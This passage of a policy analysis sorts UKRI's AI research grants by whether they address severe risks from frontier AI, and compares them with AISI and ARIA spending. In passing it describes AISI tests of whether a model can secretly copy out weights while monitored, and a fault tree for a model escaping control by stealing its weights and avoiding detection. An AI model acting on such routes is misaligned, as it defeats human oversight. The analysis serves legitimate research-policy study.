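None of the awards in these programmes whose aims are public was made to understand or reduce severe risks from frontier AI. On a strict reading, therefore, none of the roughly £194 million (£161 million without TAS) went to frontier safety. On a generous reading, about £15 million did, nearly all of it through two awards. The arithmetic is simple, but some awards are hard to classify.

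### What goes into the total

The six programmes total £193.9 million: TAS (£33 million), RAi UK (£35 million), BRAID (£15.9 million), the nine AI hubs (£80 million), the partnership with the United States (£9 million) and BridgeAI's competition for trustworthy AI (£21 million). Because TAS began in 2020, the total without it, £160.9 million, is the better figure for judging what UKRI did once ministers were talking about frontier AI.

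These six already include several well-publicised sums: the Keystone grants, the £4 million that UKRI added for RAi UK in May 2024, and both BRAID sums announced with the hubs. University press releases can also lead to double counting. For example, the £1 million grant that Durham University announced is its share of the £10 million Erlangen hub.

The total excludes £21 million of the £54 million for "secure AI" that UKRI cited when it announced RAi UK in June 2023. According to UKRI, £13 million of this was for using AI to reach net zero, and £8 million was for two fellowships, one on drug and food design and the other on medical imaging. None of this money funded frontier safety. The total also excludes the £10 million for regulators, which was not a UKRI research programme, and the AI Security Institute's own grants, although EPSRC and Innovate UK helped its staff judge one round of them.

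The six sums are not all calculated the same way. The £80 million is what EPSRC pays for the hubs, whereas RAi UK's £35 million is probably the full cost. Counting RAi UK the same way as the hubs would lower the total by £6 million or £7 million. All six are announced figures, so anyone repeating the count should check them against Gateway to Research, UKRI's public grants database, which gives a value for each award.

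The announced figures for the hubs can at least be checked against each other. The University of Bristol's *School of Mathematics join national AI mission* gives £21 million for Bristol's two hubs. AI4CI accounts for £12 million and INFORMED-AI for the remaining £9 million. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh secures £24 million boost for AI innovation* covers CHAI and APRIL, so each must have received the £12 million maximum. *The Future of AI is on the Edge* (Ojha, 2025) gives £12 million for the Edge AI hub, where Ojha leads the AI theme. If the Generative Models hub also received the maximum, the full cost of the nine hubs is £100 million, and EPSRC's 80% share is exactly £80 million.

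### Five codes

Each award gets one code, based on what its funder or its own team says it is for:

- **Frontier safety:** the aim is to understand or reduce severe risks from frontier AI.
- **Could transfer:** the aim is to understand, measure, verify or secure AI systems in general, and someone could apply the results to frontier models.
- **Domain trustworthiness:** the aim is to make particular applications of AI reliable and accountable.
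- **Ethics, regulation and public engagement:** the aim is to decide how people should use and govern AI, or to involve and train them.
- **No safety aim:** the aim is better AI, or the use of AI for something else.

The hubs show how the codes work in practice.

| Hub | Full cost (£m) | EPSRC's share (£m) | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbAI | 9 | 7.2 | Could transfer |
| Erlangen | 10 | 8.0 | Could transfer |
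| INFORMED-AI | 9 | 7.2 | Could transfer |
| Generative Models | 12 | 9.6 | Could transfer |
| National Edge AI | 12 | 9.6 | Could transfer |
| CHAI | 12 | 9.6 | Domain trustworthiness |
| AI4CI | 12 | 9.6 | No safety aim |
| APRIL | 12 | 9.6 | No safety aim |
| AIchemy | 12 | 9.6 | No safety aim |

AI4CI works on pandemics and financial instability, but it is on the last line of codes because it uses AI against those dangers and does not study dangers from AI. Erlangen only just qualifies as work that could transfer. UKRI describes its purpose as using mathematics "to enhance AI methods", which on its own is not a safety aim, but the team also promised to find out when and why models fail.

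Other programmes had to be classified more roughly. In TAS, the Verifiability and Functionality nodes count as work that could transfer to frontier safety. The Governance and Regulation node and the responsibility grants count as ethics and regulation. Everything else in TAS, including the hub, counts as domain trustworthiness. In BRAID, only the assurance platform for digital twins is technical enough to transfer.

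All three Keystone projects fall under domain trustworthiness. PHAWM was the hardest to classify, because its audit method would work in many fields, but each audit concerns one application and the people it affects. Among RAi UK's smaller projects, DOMINOS has rule-checking software that could be used elsewhere. The remaining £24.3 million is under ethics, regulation and public engagement because that best describes RAi UK's overall purpose. Much of it pays for the consortium itself, and some funds smaller projects that belong under domain trustworthiness.

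Of BridgeAI's 21 second-phase projects, the six or so tools for checking AI products count as domain trustworthiness, and the other 15 count as having no safety aim. The funding split assumes that each project received the average grant. The £2 million for feasibility studies is not coded because UKRI described the 42 studies only as a group. The American partnership is not coded because UKRI has published no list of projects.

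| Programme (£m) | Awards | Frontier safety | Could transfer | Domain trustworthiness | Ethics, regulation, public | No safety aim | No code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAS | Up to 11 | 0 | 6.0 | 20.7 | 6.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 33.0 |
| RAi UK | 43 | 0 | 0.2 | 10.5 | 24.3 | 0 | 0 | 35.0 |
| BRAID | 45 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 15.7 | 0 | 0 | 15.9 |
| AI hubs | 9 | 0 | 41.6 | 9.6 | 0 | 28.8 | 0 | 80.0 |
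| US partnership | Not listed | – | – | – | – | – | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| BridgeAI | 63 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 0 | 13.6 | 2.0 | 21.0 |
| **Total** | | **0** | **48.0** | **46.2** | **46.2** | **42.4** | **11.1** | **193.9** |

(The number for RAi UK covers its research, skills, fellowship and collaboration grants. The number for BRAID covers scoping projects, fellowships, demonstrators and the projects with American researchers, though the last group may not be part of the £15.9 million. Some BridgeAI companies won in both phases.)

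The four categories other than frontier safety each received between 22% and 25% of the total. Individual programmes divided their money much less evenly. RAi UK and BRAID, the two with "responsible AI" in their names, spent less than 1% of their combined £50.9 million on technical work that could transfer to frontier models. Nearly 90% of work of this kind was in the hubs, which EPSRC had set up to advance AI and its uses.

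Another person could easily code some of these differently. Moving the three foundations hubs to "no safety aim" would take £22.4 million out of the "could transfer" column. The split would also have changed if other bids had won. Cambridge's losing MOSAIC bid would have counted as work that could transfer, and a bid on managing the buildings of megacities, which EPSRC (2023) lists among the outlines that reached the full-proposal stage, would have counted as having no safety aim. None of these changes would put any money in the first column.

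### The awards that are hardest to place

AdSoLve is the Keystone project that most plausibly counts as frontier safety. Its work on benchmarks for language models resembles that of a government testing institute, and its paper on chains of thought is relevant to human oversight.

AdSoLve aims to make language models dependable in medicine and law. It will succeed if a doctor or solicitor can tell when to rely on a summary. A model could do very well on the project's benchmark and still help plan a cyberattack, because testing for that is outside the benchmark's purpose. AdSoLve therefore belongs under domain trustworthiness, even though some of its papers go beyond that.

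The AI Hub in Generative Models is harder to classify. In an early description, the hub said that researchers still need to work out how to understand generative models' "reliability and adherence to ethical norms". No other hub's published aims come closer to alignment, and this hub studies the kind of model that frontier safety is concerned with.

The hub's working groups, however, suggest a focus on applications. They include one on biological data, one on designing molecules and one that connects the hub with health experts, according to the AI Hub in Generative Models' *Get involved in the hub*. The biology group is exploring generative models for DNA, RNA and protein sequences. This is close to what AISI calls dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that could also help someone do harm. But the group describes the benefits of building such models and gives no sign of studying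 their misuse. The hub's money therefore stays in the "could transfer" column.

The Edge AI hub has a strand with a similar claim. Lancaster University's *Edge AI hub receives £500k funding for research into cyber threats* describes research on cyber risks to AI, including generative AI, "at the edge". Peter Garraghan, who leads the strand, is also chief executive of Mindgard, the AI security company that came out of the TAS programme. His team's methods of attacking generative models may well resemble those frontier developers use on their own models, but the purpose is still to protect systems on local devices.

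RAi UK's project on AI regulation in safety-critical systems is clearly domain trustworthiness rather than frontier safety, despite its misleading name. Engineers use "safety-critical" for equipment whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft and ships, and a better autopilot doesn't reduce the risks of a general-purpose model.

Counting awards described with the word "safe" would give a very different answer of £49.4 million, or 31% of the total without TAS, but none of the descriptions mentions a severe risk from frontier AI. Durham University uses the word for the Erlangen hub (£8 million), and UKRI uses it for the American partnership (£9 million) and BridgeAI's competition (£21 million). Imperial College London's *CHAI* says AI needs causal methods to be "technically and clinically safe" (£9.6 million). East Midlands Business Link's *Nottingham academics receive funding to help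 make AI safe to use* applies the word to RAi UK's seven Impact Accelerator projects, which shared £1.8 million.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives examples of qualifying aims. The institute studies whether AI can help with cyberattacks, dangerous science and other crime, and whether a system could escape human control. One of its tests checks whether a model can secretly copy out another model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) while doing a legitimate task under a second model's monitoring. An award with an aim like that would be easy to recognise, and none of the six programmes contains one.

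AISI's list is in some ways broader than the strict test. It includes the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people, which is close to the concern behind AEGIS, RAi UK's small project on AI companions that seem to understand feelings. Using AISI's list instead might therefore add AEGIS, and perhaps £0.2 million, to the total.

### Zero, or about £15 million

On a strict count, none of the money went to frontier safety. That figure could be slightly too low, because the count treats most of RAi UK's smaller projects as a block, which might include a frontier safety project. These projects averaged no more than about £260,000 each, so one or two would barely change the share. The American partnership could raise it to 5.6% of the £160.9 million if all of the partnership's funding went to frontier safety, but that is very unlikely, since UKRI said that the scheme also covered AI for scientific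 uses.

The generous figure includes every award, whatever its purpose, whose main subject is how general-purpose or generative models behave: what they get wrong, how to attack them, or how to make them more reliable.

| Award | Amount (£m) | Why it might count |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Models hub | 9.6 | Reliability of the technology behind frontier AI |
| AdSoLve | 3.5 | Tests of large language models |
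| Algomo (BridgeAI) | 0.9 | Reducing false statements by chatbots |
| Lancaster strand of the Edge AI hub | 0.5 | Attacks on generative AI |
| AEGIS (RAi UK) | 0.2 | Manipulation by AI companions |
| Red-teaming fellowship (BRAID) | 0.1 | A technique that frontier developers use |
| **Total** | **14.8** | |

The amounts for Algomo, AEGIS and the fellowship are estimates based on the average or likely size of grants in each scheme.

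The generous total of £14.8 million is 9.2% of the £160.9 million. Almost all of the difference between zero and this total comes from counting research regardless of its purpose, and one hub accounts for 65% of the difference. The total includes that hub's whole budget, including its work on molecules and medicine. If only a fifth of that budget were for reliability in general, the total would fall to £7.1 million, or 4.4%.

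An even more generous count, which includes everything that could transfer to frontier safety, raises the figure to about £47 million, or 29%. This requires treating a better way to calculate the uncertainty in a weather forecast as AI safety.

Zero is the better estimate of how much UKRI set out to spend on frontier safety. The £14.8 million is more useful as a rough measure of existing spending on people with relevant skills and access to the right kind of model.

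### What the researchers published

Researchers often end up working on something outside their grant's stated aims, so it is useful to check whether papers from 2025 and 2026 that acknowledge these grants deal with alignment, dangerous capabilities, human oversight or the inner workings of large models.

A small search of preprints found one paper close to frontier safety. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) evaluates how large language models handle mental health crises and acknowledges both the TAS hub and RAi UK. A bad answer to a suicidal person can lead to their death, so this is serious work on the safety of general-purpose models. The paper would pass the generous test but not the strict one, because the danger does not come from a frontier capability, deliberate misuse or a loss of control.

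Acknowledgements can reveal little about how much a grant contributed, and this paper's do not show how much of it British taxpayers paid for. The two grants supported one author, whose initials match those of Elvira Perez Vallejos and who also lists four other sources of support. Her co-authors received money from the regional government of Valencia, a Spanish chair in AI backed by European Union funds, a bank's foundation and Intel.

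Searches for papers acknowledging the Generative Models and Erlangen hubs found none. This is weak evidence, because authors word acknowledgements in many ways and search engines do not always index them. The searches also did not cover the other seven hubs, BRAID or the Keystone projects, where they would certainly have found some. The chain-of-thought study by Lewis-Lim and colleagues came from AdSoLve, and RAi UK's recent paper on preference optimisation is also relevant to alignment.

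The outputs are somewhat closer to frontier safety than the aims. A few papers suggest that the strict figure understates the frontier safety work the money produced, although they don't make a medical and legal project a frontier safety project. A proper search might find a dozen more papers like these, or only two or three.

Anyone doing that search should use grant numbers. RAi UK's is EP/Y009800/1 and the TAS hub's is EP/V00784X/1. The numbers for the hubs in EPSRC's lists of shortlisted bids are not their grant numbers. EPSRC (2023) gives CHAI's outline bid as EP/Y00759X/1, but its grant is EP/Y028856/1, so a search for the first number would probably miss every paper the hub has funded.

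The Erlangen AI Hub's recruitment gives a hint of its direction before the papers appear. It has hired Konstantin Kueffner, whose interests include formal verification and runtime verification. Runtime verification looks like the easiest TAS method to apply to frontier models. In 2026 the hub also held a conference on the mathematical foundations of AI, which it described as taking place amid news stories about AI autonomy. Neither is a project on loss of control, but the hub could start one fairly easily.

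### No official figure to compare

There appears to be no independent estimate of Britain's spending on frontier safety research to check these figures against. UKRI may not be able to supply one. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* found that UKRI needs better data to identify where its resources are going. Categorising projects as "responsible AI" or "AI safety" in that data would not help much unless UKRI also recorded which risks each project was about.

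UKRI has planned, and may have begun, a five-year evaluation of EPSRC's AI investments from 2013 to 2029. According to the contract notice, the first phase was to assess past investments in 2024–25, and the second was to examine the health of British AI research in 2026. The third and last, due in 2029–30 after the hubs' grants have ended, is to include results from the hubs' main years. The notice describes an evaluation of impact and does not mention a breakdown by type of risk.

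The six programmes are also only part of UKRI's spending on AI. In February 2024, UKRI put its whole portfolio of AI investments at £1 billion, about six times the programmes' total excluding TAS. Academics can also apply to EPSRC at any time to fund their own ideas, and some of those grants may well be for alignment or interpretability. Finding no frontier safety funding in these programmes therefore would not show that UKRI provided none.

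The count's largest omission is probably the training of people who later work on frontier safety. A young statistician might spend three years at ProbAI on the calibration of large models and then join AISI or a frontier developer, but the grant would still count as £0 for frontier safety. The same is true of a TAS engineer who learned to write specifications for drones and now writes them for AI agents.

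No public figures show how often this happens. The hubs can train only some of the people who might make such a move, because their grants cannot pay for PhD students, a rule UKRI set in its call for the six applied hubs. They employ researchers who already have doctorates, and the AI Hub in Generative Models expects to recruit them until 2029. UKRI funds PhD students through separate training centres, including one called Safe and Trusted AI. To measure the effect, UKRI would have to ask former staff and students where they work and what they work on. It would then have to compare them with similar researchers who never had the funding, since some would have gone into AI safety anyway.

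## Why frontier safety was funded through other bodies

Most of Britain's public money for research on severe risks from frontier AI came from outside UKRI, through AISI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public agency that backs risky, long-term research.

### How the government divided the work

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023, between the deadlines for outline and full proposals for the AI hubs. Its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives AISI three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers.

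DSIT listed four priorities for the tests: abilities that help people do harm, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control, including whether a model can deceive its operators or copy itself. For effects on society, DSIT named several British organisations and programmes whose work AISI would build on, including BRAID and RAi UK, but it named no university programme for loss of control.

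DSIT also wanted AISI to concentrate on research that universities and companies could not do or were not doing. No UKRI programme was working on loss of control, so AISI took on the subject by default. RAi UK accepted much the same division in its Keystone call, which opened the same month and pointed bidders towards shorter-term risks.

AISI could work on societal risks as well as frontier safety. Its early plans included tests for bias and discrimination, and its research agenda still covers manipulation and AI's wider effects on the economy and society. UKRI's programmes in practice covered only the societal risks.

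### What the other bodies spend

| Funding | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's budget | £66 million | 2025–26 |
| AISI's planned budget | £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
| Extra money for AISI | £120 million | Announced October 2026 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Whole programme |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Total from all backers |
| Systemic safety grants | Up to £4 million | First phase |

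The budget figures come from DSIT (2025). The department planned £38.6 billion for UKRI over the same four years, about 160 times what it planned for AISI. The extra £120 million comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The rows should not be added together, because AISI and ARIA both support the Alignment Project.

Safeguarded AI is ARIA's attempt to find mathematical assurances for powerful AI systems. The programme planned to build a "gatekeeper" AI and test it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. For comparison, Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder and Transformer's own main funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight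 projects in 2024.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, which offers grants of up to £1 million. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million, and new partners, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, raised the total to £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. One of the 60 winning teams, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is applying incentive theory to the control of AI systems. Another, at Stanford, is trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict.

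UKRI has publicly backed alignment research since 2025 as one of the Alignment Project's funders. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, EPSRC's head, Charlotte Deane, described the partnership as a bridge between basic science and the practical problems of alignment. The announcements don't give UKRI's share of the money. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had promised another round in summer 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme that year is unlikely. It expects to offer other academic grants.

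### The systemic safety grants

UKRI was much more closely involved in AISI's first grant scheme. AISI announced the scheme at the Seoul summit in May 2024, in the UK government's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024). Applications opened five months later, under a name that no longer included "Fast".

The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) distinguishes systemic safety from model safety. Model safety means making the model itself less dangerous, for example by testing what it can do and adding safeguards, while systemic safety means protecting the society that uses it. If a model can help with cyberattacks, a model safety team measures how much it helps, and a systemic safety team looks for weak points in a power grid that such an attack could exploit. The institute wanted projects on problems likely to arise within two to five years and hoped to find researchers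 it did not already know.

Each project could receive up to £200,000. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported a first phase of £4 million out of a planned £8.5 million. EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the reviews. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, which were then assessed by a panel chaired by Siân John of the cybersecurity company NCC Group. The organisers had reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random, which some funders do when bids are too close to rank. AISI then chose the final 20 projects, about one in 15 applications, whereas government officials do not choose the winners in UKRI's own competitions.

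The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the awards. Many resemble projects in the UKRI programmes. The Health and Safety Executive's science centre is studying AI at high-hazard sites, and Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is designing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. Other teams are working on AI in courts, wearable devices that threaten privacy, and AI systems that can work out where a photograph was taken.

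About five of the 20 are closer to frontier safety, judging by their titles and AISI's short descriptions. An Oxford team is working on how to test and certify AI agents that operate a computer. Groups at Edinburgh, King's College London and Leeds are studying how AI agents cooperate or compete, including whether they might collude without being designed to. Another Oxford project, by the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, is about how an AI system should decide when neither of two options is clearly better. Even if all five passed the strict test, they would account for at most £1 million.

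The scheme funded some new researchers, but at least four awards went to people or companies that UKRI's programmes already supported: Michael Bronstein of the Erlangen hub, Themis Prodromakis of APRIL, Gina Neff of RAi UK, and Newton's Tree, a BridgeAI winner. The awards funded them to work on a different question.

AISI does not appear to have published findings from the scheme as a whole or opened a second phase. This matters because one of its main tests of success was whether the first phase would identify promising directions for larger grants. AISI planned to award the money in February 2025 and expected the projects to take about 12 months. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page still listed them as in their "delivery period", but it also advertised a webinar from June 2025, so it may have been out of date.

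### Timing

The simplest explanation for the split is that UKRI wrote its calls too early. This is largely true of the hubs, which account for half of the £160.9 million, because EPSRC had fixed their terms a year before the summit.

But the dates of the calls can't be the whole explanation. After the summit, UKRI and RAi UK decided or announced how to use roughly £30 million, including the Keystone grants, the £4 million added to RAi UK, BRAID's second phase and the American partnership. None of that money is known to have gone to frontier safety.

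The way UKRI awards money also made it slow to react. By contrast, ARIA cancelled a Safeguarded AI competition shortly before the deadline, after paying for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop machine learning for the programme. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's director said that progress over the last four or five frontier models had led him to expect many of the planned capabilities to arrive anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the programme's shift towards mathematical tools and cybersecurity.

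This was hard on the teams that had spent months on their bids, and a director's forecast can be wrong. UKRI's slower process protects researchers from such changes, but it also means that a hub designed before ChatGPT will keep much the same plan until 2029.

### Consultation and panels

Another explanation is that UKRI and its programmes consulted too few people who worried about severe risks. The best evidence comes from RAi UK, which held town halls and sector-based discussions where people were more likely to raise problems they had already met at work. BRAID's partners and directors also came mainly from research on AI's present effects on society.

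The case against the review panels is weaker. EPSRC and Innovate UK used their usual kind of outside review in the systemic safety scheme, and several projects on the behaviour of AI agents passed. This suggests that UKRI's reviewers could recognise such work when a call covered it. The comparison is imperfect because AISI set the subject and made the final decisions.

Researchers also change what they propose to suit the call. Bronstein's bid for the Erlangen hub was about geometry and topology. For the systemic grants, he and colleagues in Canada proposed work on trustworthy AI agents that deal with the accuracy of information. That is a very different subject, though it isn't clearly frontier safety either. The scope of the calls probably mattered more than who assessed the proposals.

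Universities might have had few good proposals on severe risks in 2023. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project show that many people wanted to do alignment research two years later, but the applications came from 466 institutions worldwide, and the published totals don't separate out the British ones.

### Access to models and computing power

AISI had resources that a university could not easily get. Leading AI companies had promised the Taskforce priority access to their models, and DSIT wanted the same for AISI. The institute was also to have priority on the government's new supercomputers. Some tests also need secret information. Judging whether a model's advice on a chemical weapon would work requires knowing how to make the weapon, and DSIT argued that only governments could run such tests.

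These are strong reasons to test dangerous capabilities in a government institute, but weaker reasons for the absence of alignment research from UKRI's programmes. Much of that research is mathematics, economics or computer science theory, which needs no special access. Experiments on open models can also be useful, as AdSoLve's work on chains of thought showed.

Lack of money was one obstacle to larger experiments, and a funder can remove it. The Alignment Project offers up to £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits for experiments "beyond typical academic reach", and UKRI could have tried to arrange something similar for a hub. UKRI could not have guaranteed access to unreleased models, but neither can AISI, which depends on the companies' cooperation.

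Timing explains where the largest share of the money went, and access is the best reason for giving AISI the most sensitive tests. Once AISI existed, UKRI had less reason to reconsider its own programmes, because another part of government was responsible for severe risks. This seems to me the most plausible account of the years after 2023, although no published document records such a decision by UKRI.

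### Present harms and severe risks

Many people think UKRI was right to concentrate on harms that are already happening. They argue that biased hiring tools and false police matches hurt people now, and that companies have little commercial reason to study these harms, so a public funder should support the research. The House of Lords committee's warning about "improbable" risks and the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint about regulators' weak powers, both from February 2024, fit this view.

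The legal scholar Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, extends the argument to AISI. She objects to its change of name and its narrower focus on security, which she believes leaves harms such as discrimination without proper study. She goes too far when she writes that AISI now focuses only on security risks, since its agenda also includes loss of control and the effects of AI on society. But she makes a good general point that risks remain speculative until somebody researches them.

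That point also helps the other side, because a lack of academic evidence about loss of control proves very little if nobody in a university has money to study it. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" when he launched the Alignment Project. He was asking for support for his own field, but the concern has grown since. In November 2026 AISI told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI also reported evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models is speeding up development, in a part of the letter that Burnham read out in the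 exchange published in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

People on this side also object to the word "safety". Descriptions of almost a third of the money used the word "safe", yet on a strict count none of the money went to frontier safety. A minister or journalist reading the announcements could easily have thought that universities had the problem under control.

Defenders of UKRI can reply that nobody misused the word "safety", because DSIT defined AI safety in AISI's founding paper as dealing with all harms, deliberate or accidental, to one person or the whole world. They can also note that AISI's £60 million a year is about six times what RAi UK and BRAID cost together, so it is hard to argue that the government as a whole neglected severe risks in favour of ethics.

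A government institute such as AISI can't replace university research. AISI does not publish all of its methods, because some are too sensitive, and ministers can change its priorities, as they did in 2025. University researchers can publish openly, criticise the government and train students who later work elsewhere. AISI's grants help, but its Alignment Project is international and may not run again soon.

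The two kinds of work share some methods. AISI's autonomous systems team uses fault tree analysis, which engineers developed for industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team starts with a disaster and works backwards to the failures that would have to combine to cause it. For a model escaping human control, the tree might include stealing its own weights, finding computers to run on and avoiding detection. AISI can then test each ability separately. TAS engineers and the RAi UK team that studied AI in ships and aircraft would find this approach familiar.

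Researchers can move more easily between responsible AI and frontier safety because the two share methods, but funders still have to decide which to support. A hospital's AI system doesn't usually try to deceive its examiners, so a test that works there may fail on a capable model that does try. A better test for deception also doesn't help people treated unfairly by an ordinary credit-scoring system.

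UKRI could also have funded one more hub, on severe risks, and still spent nearly all of the £160.9 million as it did. At £9.6 million, the hub would have taken about 6% of the total.

### What UKRI has done since

UKRI's AI strategy of February 2026 was its first chance to change how frontier safety funding was divided between it and other bodies. UKRI committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, its largest single area of investment in that period. The strategy mentions alignment only in passing and treats safety as one research topic among several.

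UKRI's 2031 goals for responsible and trustworthy AI again focus on trustworthiness in particular domains. It wants to see tested systems working in regulated sectors "with demonstrable safety, fairness and accountability". UKRI also plans to invest in AI agents and in systems that keep a human involved in decisions. Both could include work on human control of advanced AI, but UKRI presents them as technologies in which Britain can lead.

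UKRI could still change direction under the strategy, because it promised to publish a delivery plan "shortly" and update it regularly. In August 2026, six months later, UKRI was still making the same promise on its website. The plan will be a better guide to UKRI's direction than the strategy if it gives budgets for particular kinds of safety research.

UKRI has meanwhile put £60 million into two new laboratories. SES's *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research* describes their aims. David Barber, who also runs the Generative Models hub, leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab at UCL. His team is looking for alternatives to today's main AI methods that would use less data and computing power and reduce users' dependence on a few large companies. Jakob Foerster leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab at Oxford, which is working on AI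 that learns more effectively and adapts when circumstances change.

That description states no safety aim for either laboratory. But BOLD's subject raises an obvious safety problem, because a system that keeps learning may stop behaving as it did in testing. TAS engineers had the same problem with their drones. In a more general system, goals could change as well as skills. Unlike the hubs, the new laboratories can recruit PhD students, so they could train people to work on this problem if their leaders chose to.

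New funding for work on severe AI risks has continued to go to bodies other than UKRI. Besides the £120 million for AISI, the October 2026 package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide the lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models.
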